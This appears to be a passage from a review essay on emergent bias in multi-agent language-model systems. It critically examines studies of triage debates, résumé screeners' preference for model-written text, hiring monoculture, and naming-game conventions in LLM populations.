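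A single transcript can't show how common this is. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (Zhu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports an automated audit of 14,400 cases discussed by medical teams of language models. In 98.4% of the cases, agents repeated their initial views instead of going back to the evidence. The teams overruled a correct minority in 5.1%. However, those cases had known answers, while an agent that disagrees with its team about triage may be arguing for equal treatment without being more accurate.

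### A sex gap in the middle of the debate

Wang and colleagues found only one possible case of emergent bias, and it concerned sex. They gave Qwen3 teams male and female versions of 118 patients whose complaints could affect either sex. The agents' independent answers showed no gap between the sexes in how often they recommended imaging. During the first round of debate in the hub topology, the difference between the two versions changed for ten patients, each time towards more imaging for the man. The gap had disappeared by the final decision.

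If each change were equally likely to go either way, all ten would go in the same direction by chance about once in 500 attempts. But Wang and colleagues describe the finding as exploratory, and such a pattern could have appeared in any of six decisions and at several stages. They also tested only one model on this question.

This would be induction, a bias in the discussion that the agents did not show individually. Testing a single agent would miss it, and so would a cross-version audit of the final decision. In a hospital where doctors see only the final decision, the bias would not affect patients, but a doctor who follows the debate might order a scan because of it.

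### Why instructions and masking failed

Wang and colleagues first tried to remove the race bias at the last step. In one test they told the attending physician agent to base every decision strictly on the clinical presentation, and in another they gave it the version of the case that omitted race. Neither change moved the gap in any combination by more than about 0.02. Across all 20 combinations, the gap averaged 0.045 with the instruction and 0.044 with race omitted, almost identical to the average without either change.

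In the case of the man with a fever, the attending physician agent at the last step receives five recommendations of level 2 for the Black version and five of level 3 for the White version. It will normally follow those recommendations even if the patient's race is hidden from it, so race has to be masked before the first biased component reads the case.

Wang and colleagues then warned every agent about stereotypes and asked each to decide as it would for an identical patient from any other group. This widened the gap in 17 of the 20 combinations and raised the average from 0.044 to 0.071. They argue that correcting individual agents can't remove a disparity caused by how the team combines their answers. That is hard to reconcile with their data, in which the individual agents were biased before the team combined anything. A more likely explanation is that warning the models about race makes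 them pay more attention to it. Comparing the agents' independent answers with and without the warning would help settle this.

Fairness instructions are unreliable for single models too. In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) swapped the gender and first name in 9,346 emergency cases. When the models were told to ignore demographics, the share of pairs with different triage levels stayed at 11.7% for Gemini 3 Flash but rose from 12.7% to 34.3% for Mistral Small and from 9.9% to 38.1% for GPT-4.1 Nano. In *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026) told ten models to disregard facts such as a child's race, insurance and housing. Adding one such fact still changed the triage level in 16.0% of cases with a small Qwen model. Training the same model on triage examples reduced this to 5.3%. Part of the effect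 may come from lengthening the text, because the baseline cases had no added sentence.

Masking works better at the start. When Young and Matthews removed name, age and gender, Gemini's rate fell from 11.7% to 0.5%, about what they got by running the same text twice. DeepSeek's rate hardly moved, from 12.0% to 11.9%, but the remaining changes are presumably random, because the two texts in a pair should be identical without those details. Before masking, DeepSeek gave the woman the less urgent level about twice as often as the man, while after masking the changes split evenly, which supports this explanation.

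Wang and colleagues also tried removing race from the version every agent received. The gap was then zero by construction, and accuracy barely changed. This works in their experiment because one word carries all the information about race, but real records contain other clues. Zhang (2026) tested 32 patient characteristics that can stand in for such information in *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables*, and found that mentioning them shifted the severity that models assigned, often regardless of whether the wording was positive or negative.

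### Agents that each see a different version

Wang and colleagues prefer a method they call the diverse-perspective ensemble. Each of the five agents receives a different version of the same patient's case (White, Black, Hispanic, Asian or race-free), and the agents then debate as before. The attending physician agent reads their final answers and the race-free text.

In one example, the agents that saw the Black and Asian versions of the patient first chose triage level 3, and the other three chose level 4. After two rounds, all five chose level 3, which became the team's decision. Ordinary teams had given the White version level 4 and the Black version level 3 in two of three runs.

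The ensemble makes one decision per patient and creates all five versions whatever the patient's actual race, so its decision can't depend on the stated race, except by chance. Because this follows from the design, Wang and colleagues instead report an internal gap, the difference after the last round between the agents that saw the Black and White versions.

In the shared pool, the internal gap was 67% to 94% smaller than the gap in the ordinary teams' final decisions. This compares two different kinds of gap, but the reduction is also large relative to the gap in the ordinary teams' last round of debate. In the ring, the internal gap fell in all five models as well. Results were mixed in the hub, where Mistral's gap changed direction and grew from 0.025 to 0.039.

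The chain was the clear failure. In the chain, the agent with the White version goes first and reads no other agent's output, while the agent with the Black version reads only the first agent's output. The internal gap widened in three of the five models, and in Mistral it rose from 0.053 to 0.138.

These figures show whether agents given different versions of the text persuade one another. They are much less informative about what happens to patients, because even the chain reaches the same final decision for a Black and a White patient with identical symptoms. Giving every agent the race-free text also achieves this, with similar accuracy and without four extra versions. Wang and colleagues argue that the ensemble could still help when a record contains indirect clues to race that masking would miss, but they haven't tested this because their experiments changed only the explicit label.

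A team of five different models also did fairly well without any of these measures. In the shared pool, its gap fell from 0.044 in the independent answers to 0.017 in the final decision. This final gap was smaller than that of every single-model team in the same topology, but the result comes from only three runs.

### One agent or nine

Wang and colleagues' agents all do the same job, but many organizations would divide the work and add a reviewer. *Does Splitting a Triage Decision Across Agents Hide Bias* (Arslan, 2026) simulates such a system in a disaster, with patients arriving over time and competing for a few hospital beds. Each patient has a twin with the same injuries who differs in one attribute, such as nationality, religion, body type or brand of phone. The design follows White Circle's *KillBench* (2026), which made 15 models choose between people who differed in one such attribute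 and found biases in all of them.

In one condition, a single call to GPT-4o-mini assessed the patient, allocated the bed and checked its own decision. In the other, nine agents shared these tasks, with four assessors, three allocators and two auditors. Arslan ran 192 episodes with 2,304 pairs of twins and counted a pair as biased if the twins had different outcomes.

The single agent treated 79 of 1,152 pairs unequally (6.9%), and the team of nine agents treated 70 of 1,152 unequally (6.1%). The difference is not statistically significant. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.2 percentage points in favour of the single agent to 2.8 points in favour of the team, so a modest effect either way is still possible.

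The percentages also don't show which twin did better, and Arslan did not rerun identical twins to see how often their outcomes differ by chance. Some of the 6% to 7% may be random variation like the variation Young and Matthews found with masked cases. The study used invented patients and one small model, and White Circle's results show that biases vary widely between models.

### An auditor with too many cases

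Arslan's more useful result is that 43.8% of biased outcomes went undetected in episodes where auditors could review only one decision per time step, compared with 18.4% in episodes where they could review every decision.

An auditor can miss a biased decision by never reviewing it, which is a failure of coverage, or by reviewing it and approving it, which is a failure of judgment. The share of biased outcomes caught is the product of the two rates:

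caught = coverage × judgment

With unlimited reviews this is 100% × 81.6% = 81.6%. With limited reviews it is 65.6% × 85.7% = 56.2%. Arslan had expected pressure to make the auditors careless, as some research on human accountants suggests, but only coverage fell. The percentages imply quite small numbers of cases:

| Biased pairs in the nine-agent system | Unlimited reviews | Limited, in order of arrival | Limited, riskiest first |
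|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed and caught | 31 | 18 | 19 |
| Reviewed but missed | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| Never reviewed | 0 | 11 | 2 |
| Total | 38 | 32 | 24 |

With only 21 biased pairs reviewed under the limit, a moderate decline in judgment could easily have escaped notice.

The last column shows a follow-up in which the auditors started with the decisions that seemed riskiest, which were refusals of treatment and decisions whose stated reason included a protected attribute. Coverage of biased pairs rose from 65.6% to 91.7% with no additional reviews. The share caught rose from 56.2% to 79.2%, but there were so few pairs that this increase could be due to chance.

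These catch rates seem to contradict Wang and colleagues, who argue that nobody can find such bias by examining one patient at a time. The rates may be high partly because Arslan's auditors flagged many decisions. They objected to between 7% and 62% of decisions, depending on which of five policies they were checking, while the single agent objected to well under 1% of its own. If a flag on either twin counted as a catch, an auditor that flagged 60% of decisions at random would catch 84% of biased pairs. To rule out this explanation, we would need to know how often the auditors flagged twins who had been treated equally, which Arslan doesn't report.

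The auditors may also have had better clues, because the riskiest-first queue relies partly on reasons that name a protected attribute. The agents never gave such a reason in Wang and colleagues' divergent cases, so this rule would not have moved any of those cases to the front.

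## Résumés written by one model and screened by another

A job applicant may use a language model to write a résumé, and the employer may use one to screen it. Each can pass its own tests if the writing assistant improves every résumé by about the same amount and the screener treats men and women alike. But if the screener gives higher scores to prose from its own model, the two together favour applicants who used that model over equally qualified people who used another one or wrote their own. Applicants and employers choose their software separately, so probably no one tests the two together.

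Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, looked for this preference in 2,245 résumés written before language models were in wide use. They deleted the summary at the top of each résumé and had nine models write new ones from the rest. Each model, as the screener, then chose the stronger of its own summary and the original for the same person.

Xu and colleagues measure self-preference as the share of pairs in which a model picks its own summary minus the share in which it picks the other. Five large models scored between 67 and 82 percentage points after adjustments for quality. GPT-4o's 82 points mean it picked its own summary about 91% of the time. Small models had weaker preferences, at 28 points for Mistral 7B and 12 for a three-billion-parameter Llama.

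The adjustments matter because models may write better summaries than people do. Xu and colleagues controlled for length, vocabulary, tone and how closely a summary matched the rest of the résumé. They also had people judge some of the pairs, and three large models still favoured their own summaries where the human judges preferred the original. But vocabulary and tone are rough measures of quality, and each comparison had only three human judges, who saw 30 pairs each.

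To estimate the effect on hiring, Xu and colleagues had models choose four finalists from ten résumés. Five had human-written summaries, and the other five were for the same people but had summaries written by the screening model. Across 24 occupations, the résumés with model-written summaries were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist. If these figures are read as ratios, those résumés took about 2.2 to 2.5 of the four places instead of 2. The gap was largest in business jobs such as sales and accounting.

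Telling the screener to ignore whether a person or an AI had written a résumé lowered self-preference from 79 to 30 points for Llama 3.3 70B, but only from 82 to 61 for GPT-4o and from 72 to 60 for DeepSeek-V3. A majority vote among the screener and two small Llama models lowered it to between 23 and 30 points for all three screeners.

Some of the second improvement may come from noise in the small models' votes. If the two small models voted at random, they would split half the time, leaving the decision to the large model, and agree the other half, making the outcome random. This would halve self-preference, from 82 to 41 points for GPT-4o, but it would also halve the preference for better résumés.

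### Its own model or any model?

These tests always compared machine-written text with a human's, so they cannot distinguish a screener that favors only its own prose from one that favors all machine-written prose. Xu and colleagues therefore also had three models judge one another's summaries. The table shows which summaries each judge preferred, before any adjustment for quality.

| Summaries by | First model as judge | Second model as judge |
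|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o | DeepSeek by 28 points | DeepSeek by 39 points |
| DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B | DeepSeek by 69 points | DeepSeek by 7 points |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o by 45 points | Llama by 2 points |

GPT-4o and DeepSeek both preferred DeepSeek's summaries to GPT-4o's, and GPT-4o did so by a wider margin. After adjustment, DeepSeek still favoured its own summaries by 12 points over GPT-4o's and 15.5 over Llama's, while GPT-4o and Llama showed no clear self-preference. When human judgments were the standard of quality, no model significantly favoured its own text over another model's.

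Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *AI-AI Bias*, had found a similar pattern outside hiring. They gave models two descriptions of the same item, one written by a person and one by a model, and asked which product to buy or which paper to include in a literature review. To check whether the model-written descriptions were simply better, they also asked a small group of research assistants to choose. GPT-4 chose the product with GPT-4's description 88% of the time, while the research assistants chose it 28% of the time. For paper abstracts the figures were 77% and 60%, so Laurito and colleagues allow that models may just write good abstracts.

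The 2025 version of this study, published in *PNAS*, used five models as both writers and judges. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) used the study's data to separate a model's preference for its own text from a general preference for machine-written text. Suppose model A picks its own text over a human's 80% of the time and model B's text over a human's 70% of the time. If B picks its own text 80% of the time and A's 70%, the own-model premium is 10 points. If B's choices match A's, the premium is zero, and both models just find A's text more appealing.

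Across products, papers and films, the premium averaged 1.9 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.8 to 4.6. The five models' shared preference was far larger, as they chose GPT-4's product descriptions over human ones 77% to 95% of the time, compared with 36% for people.

Żatuchin also found that a model's habit of choosing by position can hide a preference. Llama 3.1 70B picked its own product descriptions over human ones 63% of the time overall, but 83% of the time when the order didn't affect its choice.

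The five models date from 2023 and 2024, and Żatuchin discloses a business interest in the question. The paper cites other studies in which judges favoured models of their own family by 3 to 12 points, so a modest effect may exist elsewhere. Still, whether an applicant uses a model at all seems to matter much more than whether it is the screener's own. If so, most of the bias is in the screener, and an employer could find it by testing the screener alone on hand-written and model-written versions of the same résumés.

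### Many employers with one screener

When many screeners share a preference, it can lead one employer after another to reject the same applicant. Suppose that five employers each wrongly reject 20% of qualified applicants. If their mistakes are independent, all five will reject 0.2⁵, or 0.032%, of those applicants. If all five use copies of one deterministic screener, which always gives the same answer to the same résumé, the share is 20%. Among 100,000 qualified applicants, 20,000 would be rejected by all five employers instead of 32. Each employer's audit would show a 20% error rate in both cases.

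These screeners' decisions combine because an applicant needs only one acceptance. The screeners don't form a pipeline in the strict sense, since none reads another's output.

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, call the result outcome homogenization and measure it with a ratio:

H = share of people whom every decision-maker fails / product of the decision-makers' failure rates

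Independent screeners have an H of 1, and the five copies have an H of 0.2/0.00032 = 625. A high H doesn't necessarily mean that many people are affected. If the shared screener wrongly rejected only 5% of applicants, H would rise to 160,000 while the share rejected everywhere would fall to 5%. An auditor should therefore report that share as well as H.

Bommasani and colleagues tested whether systems with shared components fail the same people more often. Sharing training data reliably had this effect on three fairness datasets. Results were mixed for systems that adapt the same foundation model, a large model that developers can use for many tasks. Outcomes were more alike when developers left the shared model fixed and trained only a simple final step than when they retrained the whole model. Two employers that use the same underlying model may therefore make less similar decisions than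 one would expect.

### When a more accurate screener makes hiring worse

Employers might accept these risks because a shared screener is more accurate than their own staff. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that they can still end up with worse hires. In its model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool, in random order. Each firm uses either its own human evaluator or an algorithm that gives the same ranking to any firm that uses it.

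Suppose that three candidates are worth 10, 5 and 0 to either firm. A human evaluator ranks the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. Under the Mallows model, a standard model of noisy rankings, the average value of a firm's hire is as follows:

| | Rival uses the algorithm | Rival uses a human |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses the algorithm | 6.18 | 6.38 |
| Firm uses a human | 6.14 | 6.21 |

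Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both adopt it and get 6.18 each. They would have got 6.21 each if each had used its own human evaluator. The loss falls on the firm that hires second. If the algorithm underrates the best candidate, the second firm repeats the mistake because it uses the same ranking, while an independent evaluator might notice that person.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that for any level of human accuracy, some more accurate algorithm produces this result if two conditions hold. When two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, each ranking's first choice must still be better on average than its second. The firm that hires second must also do better when the first firm's ranking is less accurate.

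In the example, the best arrangement is one firm with the algorithm and one with a human, for a total of 12.52, and the firms end up only about 1% below that. Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, prove that for any number of firms and rankings, when no firm can gain by switching, the total value of the hires is at least half of the best possible total. This result assumes, roughly, that a ranking is more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than in the wrong one. A screener biased against some group can violate that assumption, which weakens the guarantee.

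### Different models with similar mistakes

Using different models to screen résumés helps less if those models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. Some agreement is natural because some wrong answers are more plausible than others.

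Kim and colleagues also had 20 models score 60 résumés for 30 jobs, then simulated employers who each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same job. When every employer used the same model, 75% of applicants got no interviews. When each employer used a different model, about 20% got none. If the rankings were unrelated, the figure would be 0.3%.

Some of these applicants were presumably unsuitable, and interviewing fewer people doesn't necessarily mean that fewer get jobs. In a second simulation, each of 30 firms hired one person. Applicants who found a job got one they liked better when all the firms used the same model, because favoured applicants had several offers to choose from.

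Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, asked ten models from ten providers to choose between two applicants for the same job. They counted an applicant as systemically excluded if at least nine of the models picked that person less than half the time. If each model were equally likely to favour either applicant, independently of the others, about 1% of applicants would be excluded. The actual share was 5.6% with the base models, which have only learned to predict text, and 17.3% after post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions.

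Most of the increase probably came from agreement about skills and experience, so part of it may reflect better judgement. But post-training also reduced the selection rate of older applicants by 3.6 percentage points on average, and the rate fell for eight of the ten models. The post-trained models systemically excluded 20.1% of older applicants and 14.5% of younger ones. An employer would probably not escape this bias by switching providers.

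### Does mixing providers help?

One experiment seems to suggest that mixing models makes bias spread faster. In *Contagion Networks*, Liu (2026) had three agents evaluate one another's answers. An agent used a reasoning strategy more often after winning a comparison with that strategy and less often after losing. Liu measured how far each evaluator's verdicts shifted another agent's mix of strategies over 20 rounds, then combined the shifts into a score for the whole team.

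The mixed team of GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Claude scored 1.296, lower than the 1.391 scored by three DeepSeek agents, though the paper presents the mixed team as a case of cascading influence between different models. The claim that different models influence each other more strongly rests on Liu's earlier work, which found much larger shifts that this experiment did not reproduce.

The scores mean little because they measure how far an agent's strategies moved, but not whether they moved towards the evaluator's preference. When Liu replaced the evaluators with coin flips, the average shift was 0.169, slightly more than the 0.149 that real evaluators produced in the mixed team. A team's score also exceeds 1 whenever its agents influence one another at all, so a score above 1 doesn't show a cascade.

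The hiring simulation by Kim and colleagues is better evidence. In it, mixing models sharply reduced the share of applicants who got no interview. The benefit depends on how the components connect, since the mixed chain of GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-R1 agents still amplified its first agent's bias. Mixing also can't remove a preference that nearly all the models share, such as one for machine-written text or against older applicants.

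Models sold by different companies also may not actually be different. In the multiple-choice data, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both missed. To find out whether a second screener provides a second opinion, an employer would have to run both screeners on the same applicants and check whether they reject the same people.

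## Populations of language models that settle on a shared word

Screening models from different companies can agree because they started with similar preferences. Agents that interact repeatedly can also come to agree on an option that none of them preferred at first. Researchers study this with the naming game, a task so simple that they can test one agent's response to every possible history and then check whether those responses predict what a group will do.

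### The rules of the game

The review *Statistical physics of social dynamics* (2007) traces the naming game to a 1995 paper by Luc Steels on how a population could develop a vocabulary. *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems* introduced the minimal version, in which each agent keeps a list of words for one object. A speaker picks a word from its list and says it to a listener. If the listener's list already has that word, both agents delete all their other words. If not, the listener adds it. Many words circulate for a while, then one quickly takes over. Since the words are interchangeable, each should win equally often.

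In the version for language models, two agents choose a word at the same time. Each gains 100 points if the words match and loses 50 if they don't. The prompt describes the agent's last five encounters, including both players' words and the points, but doesn't mention that the agent belongs to a group. Software then draws another random pair. Most groups end up agreeing on a word, although they aren't rewarded for agreeing as a group.

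### Neutral agents and biased groups

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli ran this game with groups of 24 copies of one model in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*. In the simplest test, the agents could choose only between the letters Q and M. To measure individual bias, the researchers asked single agents with empty memories to choose a letter, and repeated this thousands of times per model.

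| Model | Single agents that chose M | Groups that settled on M |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48.7% | 40 of 40 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 50.8% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 of 40 |
| Llama 2 70B | 50.1% | 36 of 40 |

None of the individual figures differs significantly from 50%. The result for Claude's groups is weak too, since a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as 26 to 14 about 8% of the time. But chance can't explain the results for the three Llama models.

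The bias comes from how agents respond to their histories. After one encounter, a Llama 3.1 agent had the following chances of choosing M:

| The agent's word | Its partner's word | Chance of choosing M next |
|---|---|---|
| M | M | 99.0% |
| Q | Q | 0.3% |
| Q | M | 95.1% |
| M | Q | 0.5% |

The agent almost always repeats a word that matched and switches to its partner's word after a mismatch. The four histories are about equally likely at this point, so on average the agent chooses M 48.7% of the time, which is slightly less often than Q but still not significantly different from 50%.

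The bias appears after two encounters. An agent that played M and saw Q, then played Q and saw M, next chooses M 84.8% of the time. If M and Q are swapped in that history, an unbiased agent would choose Q equally often, but the agent does so only 45.1% of the time. Across the eight most likely histories of two encounters, the average chance of choosing M is 56.3%. M then appears in more successful encounters, which makes agents more likely to repeat it.

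Training a model to follow instructions doesn't seem to be the cause. Ashery and colleagues also tested the base version of Llama 3.1, using two random strings as the words. The model chose one string 50.6% of the time with an empty memory and 63.0% of the time after one encounter.

They concluded that the collective bias is hard to deduce from isolated agents. That is true of agents with empty memories, but the probabilities above also come from testing an isolated agent, and they already show the asymmetry that favours M. The next study used the same kind of measurement to predict what groups would do.

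### Amplification, induction and reversal

Flint and colleagues, who include all three of these researchers, tested Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o, Microsoft's Phi-4 and Alibaba's Qwen model QwQ-32B. They replaced the letters with eleven pairs of words from a test for social stereotypes, such as "man" and "woman" or "old" and "young". For each combination of model and word pair, they simulated 1,000 groups of 24 identical agents.

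They counted an agent as neutral only if its first choice was almost exactly even, which works out to within about 0.7 percentage points of 50%. Three pairs of words show how a group's bias can differ from that of its members, in both Llama and GPT-4o:

| Words | Single agent with no history | Most groups settle on | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| American, Mexican | Leans towards "Mexican" | "Mexican" | Amplification |
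| White, African | Neutral | "African" | Induction |
| straight, gay | Leans towards "straight" | "gay" | Reversal |

The minimal naming game can produce only the first of these effects. If its agents have a fixed preference for one word, groups settle on that word more often than individual agents choose it. Induction and reversal occur only if agents' preferences change with their histories.

A single agent's first choice also poorly predicted how groups would differ between models. Individual agents from all four models had nearly the same preference between "her" and "his", but groups of Qwen and Phi-4 agents tended to settle on "her", while groups of GPT-4o and Llama agents tended to settle on "his". At this group size, Llama groups almost always settled on the same word of a pair, while GPT-4o groups had mild collective biases.

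### Why larger groups always choose the same word

GPT-4o's mild biases became extreme in larger groups. When the choice was between "White" and "African", groups of three settled on "African" 59.9% of the time, groups of ten 72.0%, groups of 100 98.1%, and groups of 1,000 essentially always. The favoured word was more dominant in larger groups for every combination of model and words. Flint and colleagues call the favoured word the strong word and the other the weak word.

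In a small group, chance can decide the outcome early. If each agent is equally likely to choose either word, the share choosing a given word has a standard deviation of 50 percentage points divided by the square root of the group's size, which is about 16 points for 10 agents, 5 for 100 and 0.5 for 10,000. In a group of ten, a few chance matches can give the weak word a large lead, and the other agents copy it before the histories that favour the strong word have had much effect. In a group of 10,000, random leads are tiny, so even a slight but consistent pull towards the strong word decides the result.

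This also helps explain why Llama's reversal from "straight" to "gay" appears only in groups of six or more. Smaller groups often agree within a few rounds, so the agents' first choices matter more.

Above a certain size, every group that reached agreement chose the strong word. This threshold ranged from 2 agents, for Llama with "short" and "tall", to about 10,000, for Qwen with "Black" and "White". However, large Llama groups never settled on a word when choosing between "old" and "young" or "less" and "more", and a few small Qwen groups failed to settle on "husband" or "wife".

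In a statement from City St George's, the London university where Flint works, the researchers warn that testing one group size is not enough either and that "you have to sweep the range". A developer who tested ten GPT-4o agents might see a moderate preference for "African" and not expect that 1,000 agents would be certain to settle on it. But testing a range of sizes doesn't require running thousands of live models, because the researchers got most of their results from a table of one agent's responses.

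### One agent's answer to every possible memory

Each remembered encounter has four possible forms, because the agent and its partner each chose one of two words. The points follow from the words, so they add no further possibilities. There is one empty memory, 4 memories of one encounter, 16 of two, 64 of three, 256 of four and 1,024 of five, which makes

1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = (4⁶ − 1)/3 = 1,365

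Flint and colleagues wrote each of these memories into the prompt and recorded the model's probability of answering with each word. They didn't need to sample many answers, because a language model calculates a probability for every possible next piece of text. The prompt makes the model answer before explaining, so the choice always appears at a known place. The researchers took the model's scores for the two allowed words at that place and rescaled them to add up to 1.

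The resulting table is the agent's response policy for this game. To simulate a group, software gives every agent an empty memory and repeats four steps:

1. Draw two agents at random.
2. Look up each agent's current memory in the table and draw a word with the listed probability.
3. Add both words to both memories, and drop the oldest encounter if there are more than five.
4. Stop when at least 98% of recent encounters were matches, or after 1,000 rounds, where a round has as many encounters as there are agents.

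A live run with 10,000 agents and 20 rounds would need 400,000 answers from the model, and estimating how often each word wins takes many such runs. The table needs only 1,365 sets of probabilities per word pair, and software can reuse it for a group of any size.

Flint and colleagues checked the table against answers that Phi-4 wrote out in full. They used all 64 memories of three encounters, with "his" and "her" as the words and 1,000 answers per memory. Four of the 64 probabilities differed significantly at the 5% level, where chance alone would produce about three. Even in those four cases, the table and the written answers favored the same word.

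They also compared whole simulated groups with live ones for three of the 44 combinations of model and word pair, using groups of several sizes and counting how often each word won. The results matched closely, including for Llama's choice between "straight" and "gay". This check is less precise because each live figure comes from only 50 runs, or 20 for Llama. The standard error can be as high as 7 percentage points, or 11 for Llama, so small differences could have gone unnoticed. The match is still good evidence that the table captures what matters, since a test with an empty memory gets the direction wrong for Llama's pair.

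Each agent therefore already had the disposition, but a test with an empty memory examines only one of its 1,365 responses. The group's bias could be predicted without any agents interacting.

### From single responses to a whole population

Simulation shows which word wins but not why. For that, Flint and colleagues use a mean-field approximation, which describes a very large population by the share of agents with each memory and ignores random fluctuations. Let x_k be the share of agents with memory k. It changes over time as

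dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ xⱼ P_k(i, j)

The first term removes agents whose memory was k and who have just had another encounter. The double sum adds the agents who acquire memory k. An agent with memory i meets one with memory j with probability xᵢxⱼ, and P_k(i, j) is the chance that the first agent then has memory k. This chance comes from the response table. If the two agents choose the strong word with probabilities 0.8 and 0.6, the first agent will remember a match on the strong word with probability 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 and a match on the weak word with probability 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. The two kinds of mismatch have probabilities of 0.32 and 0.12.

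With five remembered encounters there are 1,365 such equations, but a much simpler invented rule shows how they work. Suppose each agent remembers only the words of its last three partners. It always chooses the strong word if at least two of them used it, never if none did, and 20% of the time if exactly one did. If a share m of a large population now uses the strong word, the share in the next round is

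m′ = m³ + 3m²(1 − m) + 0.2 × 3m(1 − m)²

The three terms are the chances that all three partners, exactly two or exactly one used the strong word, each multiplied by the agent's probability of then choosing it. Starting from an even split, m = 0.5, this gives

m′ = 0.125 + 0.375 + 0.075 = 0.575

Putting 0.575 back into the formula gives 0.67, and further rounds give 0.79, 0.91 and 0.98, as the population moves toward full agreement on the strong word. But if only 20% use the strong word at the start, the share falls to 18%, 16%, 14% and eventually zero.

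All starting points above m = 2/7, or about 29%, lead to the strong word, and those below it lead to the weak word. An outcome's basin of attraction is the set of starting points that lead to it. The strong word has the larger basin, which includes the even split from which neutral agents start.

Group size also matters in this example. If ten agents choose at random in the first round, the chance that at most two pick the strong word, which puts the group in the other basin, is 5.5%. With 100 agents, the chance that fewer than 29 pick it is less than one in 100,000. Random changes in later rounds can also push a group across the threshold, but these changes are also smaller in larger groups.

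In the real models, Flint and colleagues tested whether full agreement is stable, meaning that a small deviation from it dies out. For GPT-4o and Phi-4, agreement on either word was stable for all eleven pairs, so which word won depended on where the population started. For six of Llama's pairs, agreement was stable on only one of the two words. In a large Llama population that agreed on "straight", a few agents that switched to "gay" would grow in number. For "less" and "more", agreement on either word was unstable, which explains why large Llama groups never settled on one.

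Thus a word that never becomes the shared word in large groups may still persist if everyone already uses it. In light of this, *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) concludes that whether the shared word counts as a norm can depend on the size of the population, the model and the available words.

The mean-field equations predict the outcome only for very large populations. They can't be used to predict that 24 agents will settle on the strong word 80% of the time rather than 95%, so a developer with a group of that size would have to simulate it from the table.

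### The same table on a network

Both methods assume that any agent can meet any other. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) reused the response tables but let agents meet only their neighbours in a network. It tested 1,000 to 100,000 agents on several kinds of network, including one in which every agent has four fixed partners.

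In 40 of the 42 combinations that always reached agreement, the same word won most runs in every network. The two exceptions were the GPT-4o pairs "she"/"he" and "tall"/"short". When any agent could meet any other, "she" beat "he" in 95% of runs with 1,000 agents and in every run with more agents. When each agent had four fixed partners, "he" won 71% of runs with 1,000 agents and every run with 100,000. The result for "tall" and "short" reversed in a similar way.

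A network can also determine whether a population agrees at all. Llama populations of these sizes never settled on "young" or "old" when any agent could meet any other, but always did when each agent had four fixed partners. When Passaro and colleagues reshuffled the partners before every encounter, the populations again failed to agree. Repeated meetings between the same agents make their memories similar, whereas the mean-field equations treat two agents' memories as unrelated when they meet.

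So predicting a population's behaviour requires both the response table and the population's topology. Researchers don't need to retest the agents for each network, because software can simulate any network using the same table.

### Two response rates instead of a table

De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games*, tried to describe agents with only two numbers. Their version is closer to the original game. A speaker proposes a word, and a language model that sees the listener's list answers yes or no. Let π be the chance of a yes when the word is already on the list and φ the chance when it isn't. The minimal naming game has π = 1 and φ = 0. For a large population choosing between two words, they derived a condition for moving towards agreement:

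3π − 2φ − 1 > 0

If an agent accepts 90% of familiar words and 20% of unfamiliar ones, the result is 2.7 − 0.4 − 1 = 1.3, so the population should move towards agreement. With 50% and 40%, the result is −0.3, so the population should not move towards agreement.

The two rates are much easier to report than 1,365 probabilities, but they are less useful for prediction. De Nobili and colleagues measured them during group simulations, not beforehand, and the rates changed as the agents' lists changed. They also depended on the sampling temperature. In a small Llama model, π fell from almost 1 at the lowest temperature to about 0.55 at the highest.

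The condition also does not predict how long agreement takes. At the lowest temperature, Microsoft's Phi-3 had a π of about 0.75 and a φ near zero, which easily meets the condition. Yet 150 agents had not agreed after 175,000 encounters, because they had accumulated more than 30 words each and cleared their lists too rarely.

### How far the method reaches

The naming game suits this method because an agent's entire input is a short list of past choices. The table becomes impractical as soon as the input is richer. With W words and a memory of H encounters, the number of possible memories is

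1 + W² + W⁴ + … + W²ᴴ

This grows exponentially with H, and each extra word makes it grow faster.

| Words | Encounters remembered | Possible memories |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 1,365 |
| 2 | 10 | about 1.4 million |
| 10 | 5 | about 10 billion |

The last row is realistic, since Ashery and colleagues used ten letters and five encounters in their main experiment. When agents exchange free text, no one can list every possible history, so a tester would have to choose which ones to try. Some histories matter far more because they occur more often, but the tester may not know which without watching a group interact.

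Flint and colleagues also ran a version in which agents added short reasons for their choices. As before, groups developed biases that single agents lacked, and these biases grew with group size. They have not yet tested whether reversal also occurs in this version. The richer messages made the simulations more expensive and the mathematical analysis harder, so they used the game without reasons for their main results.

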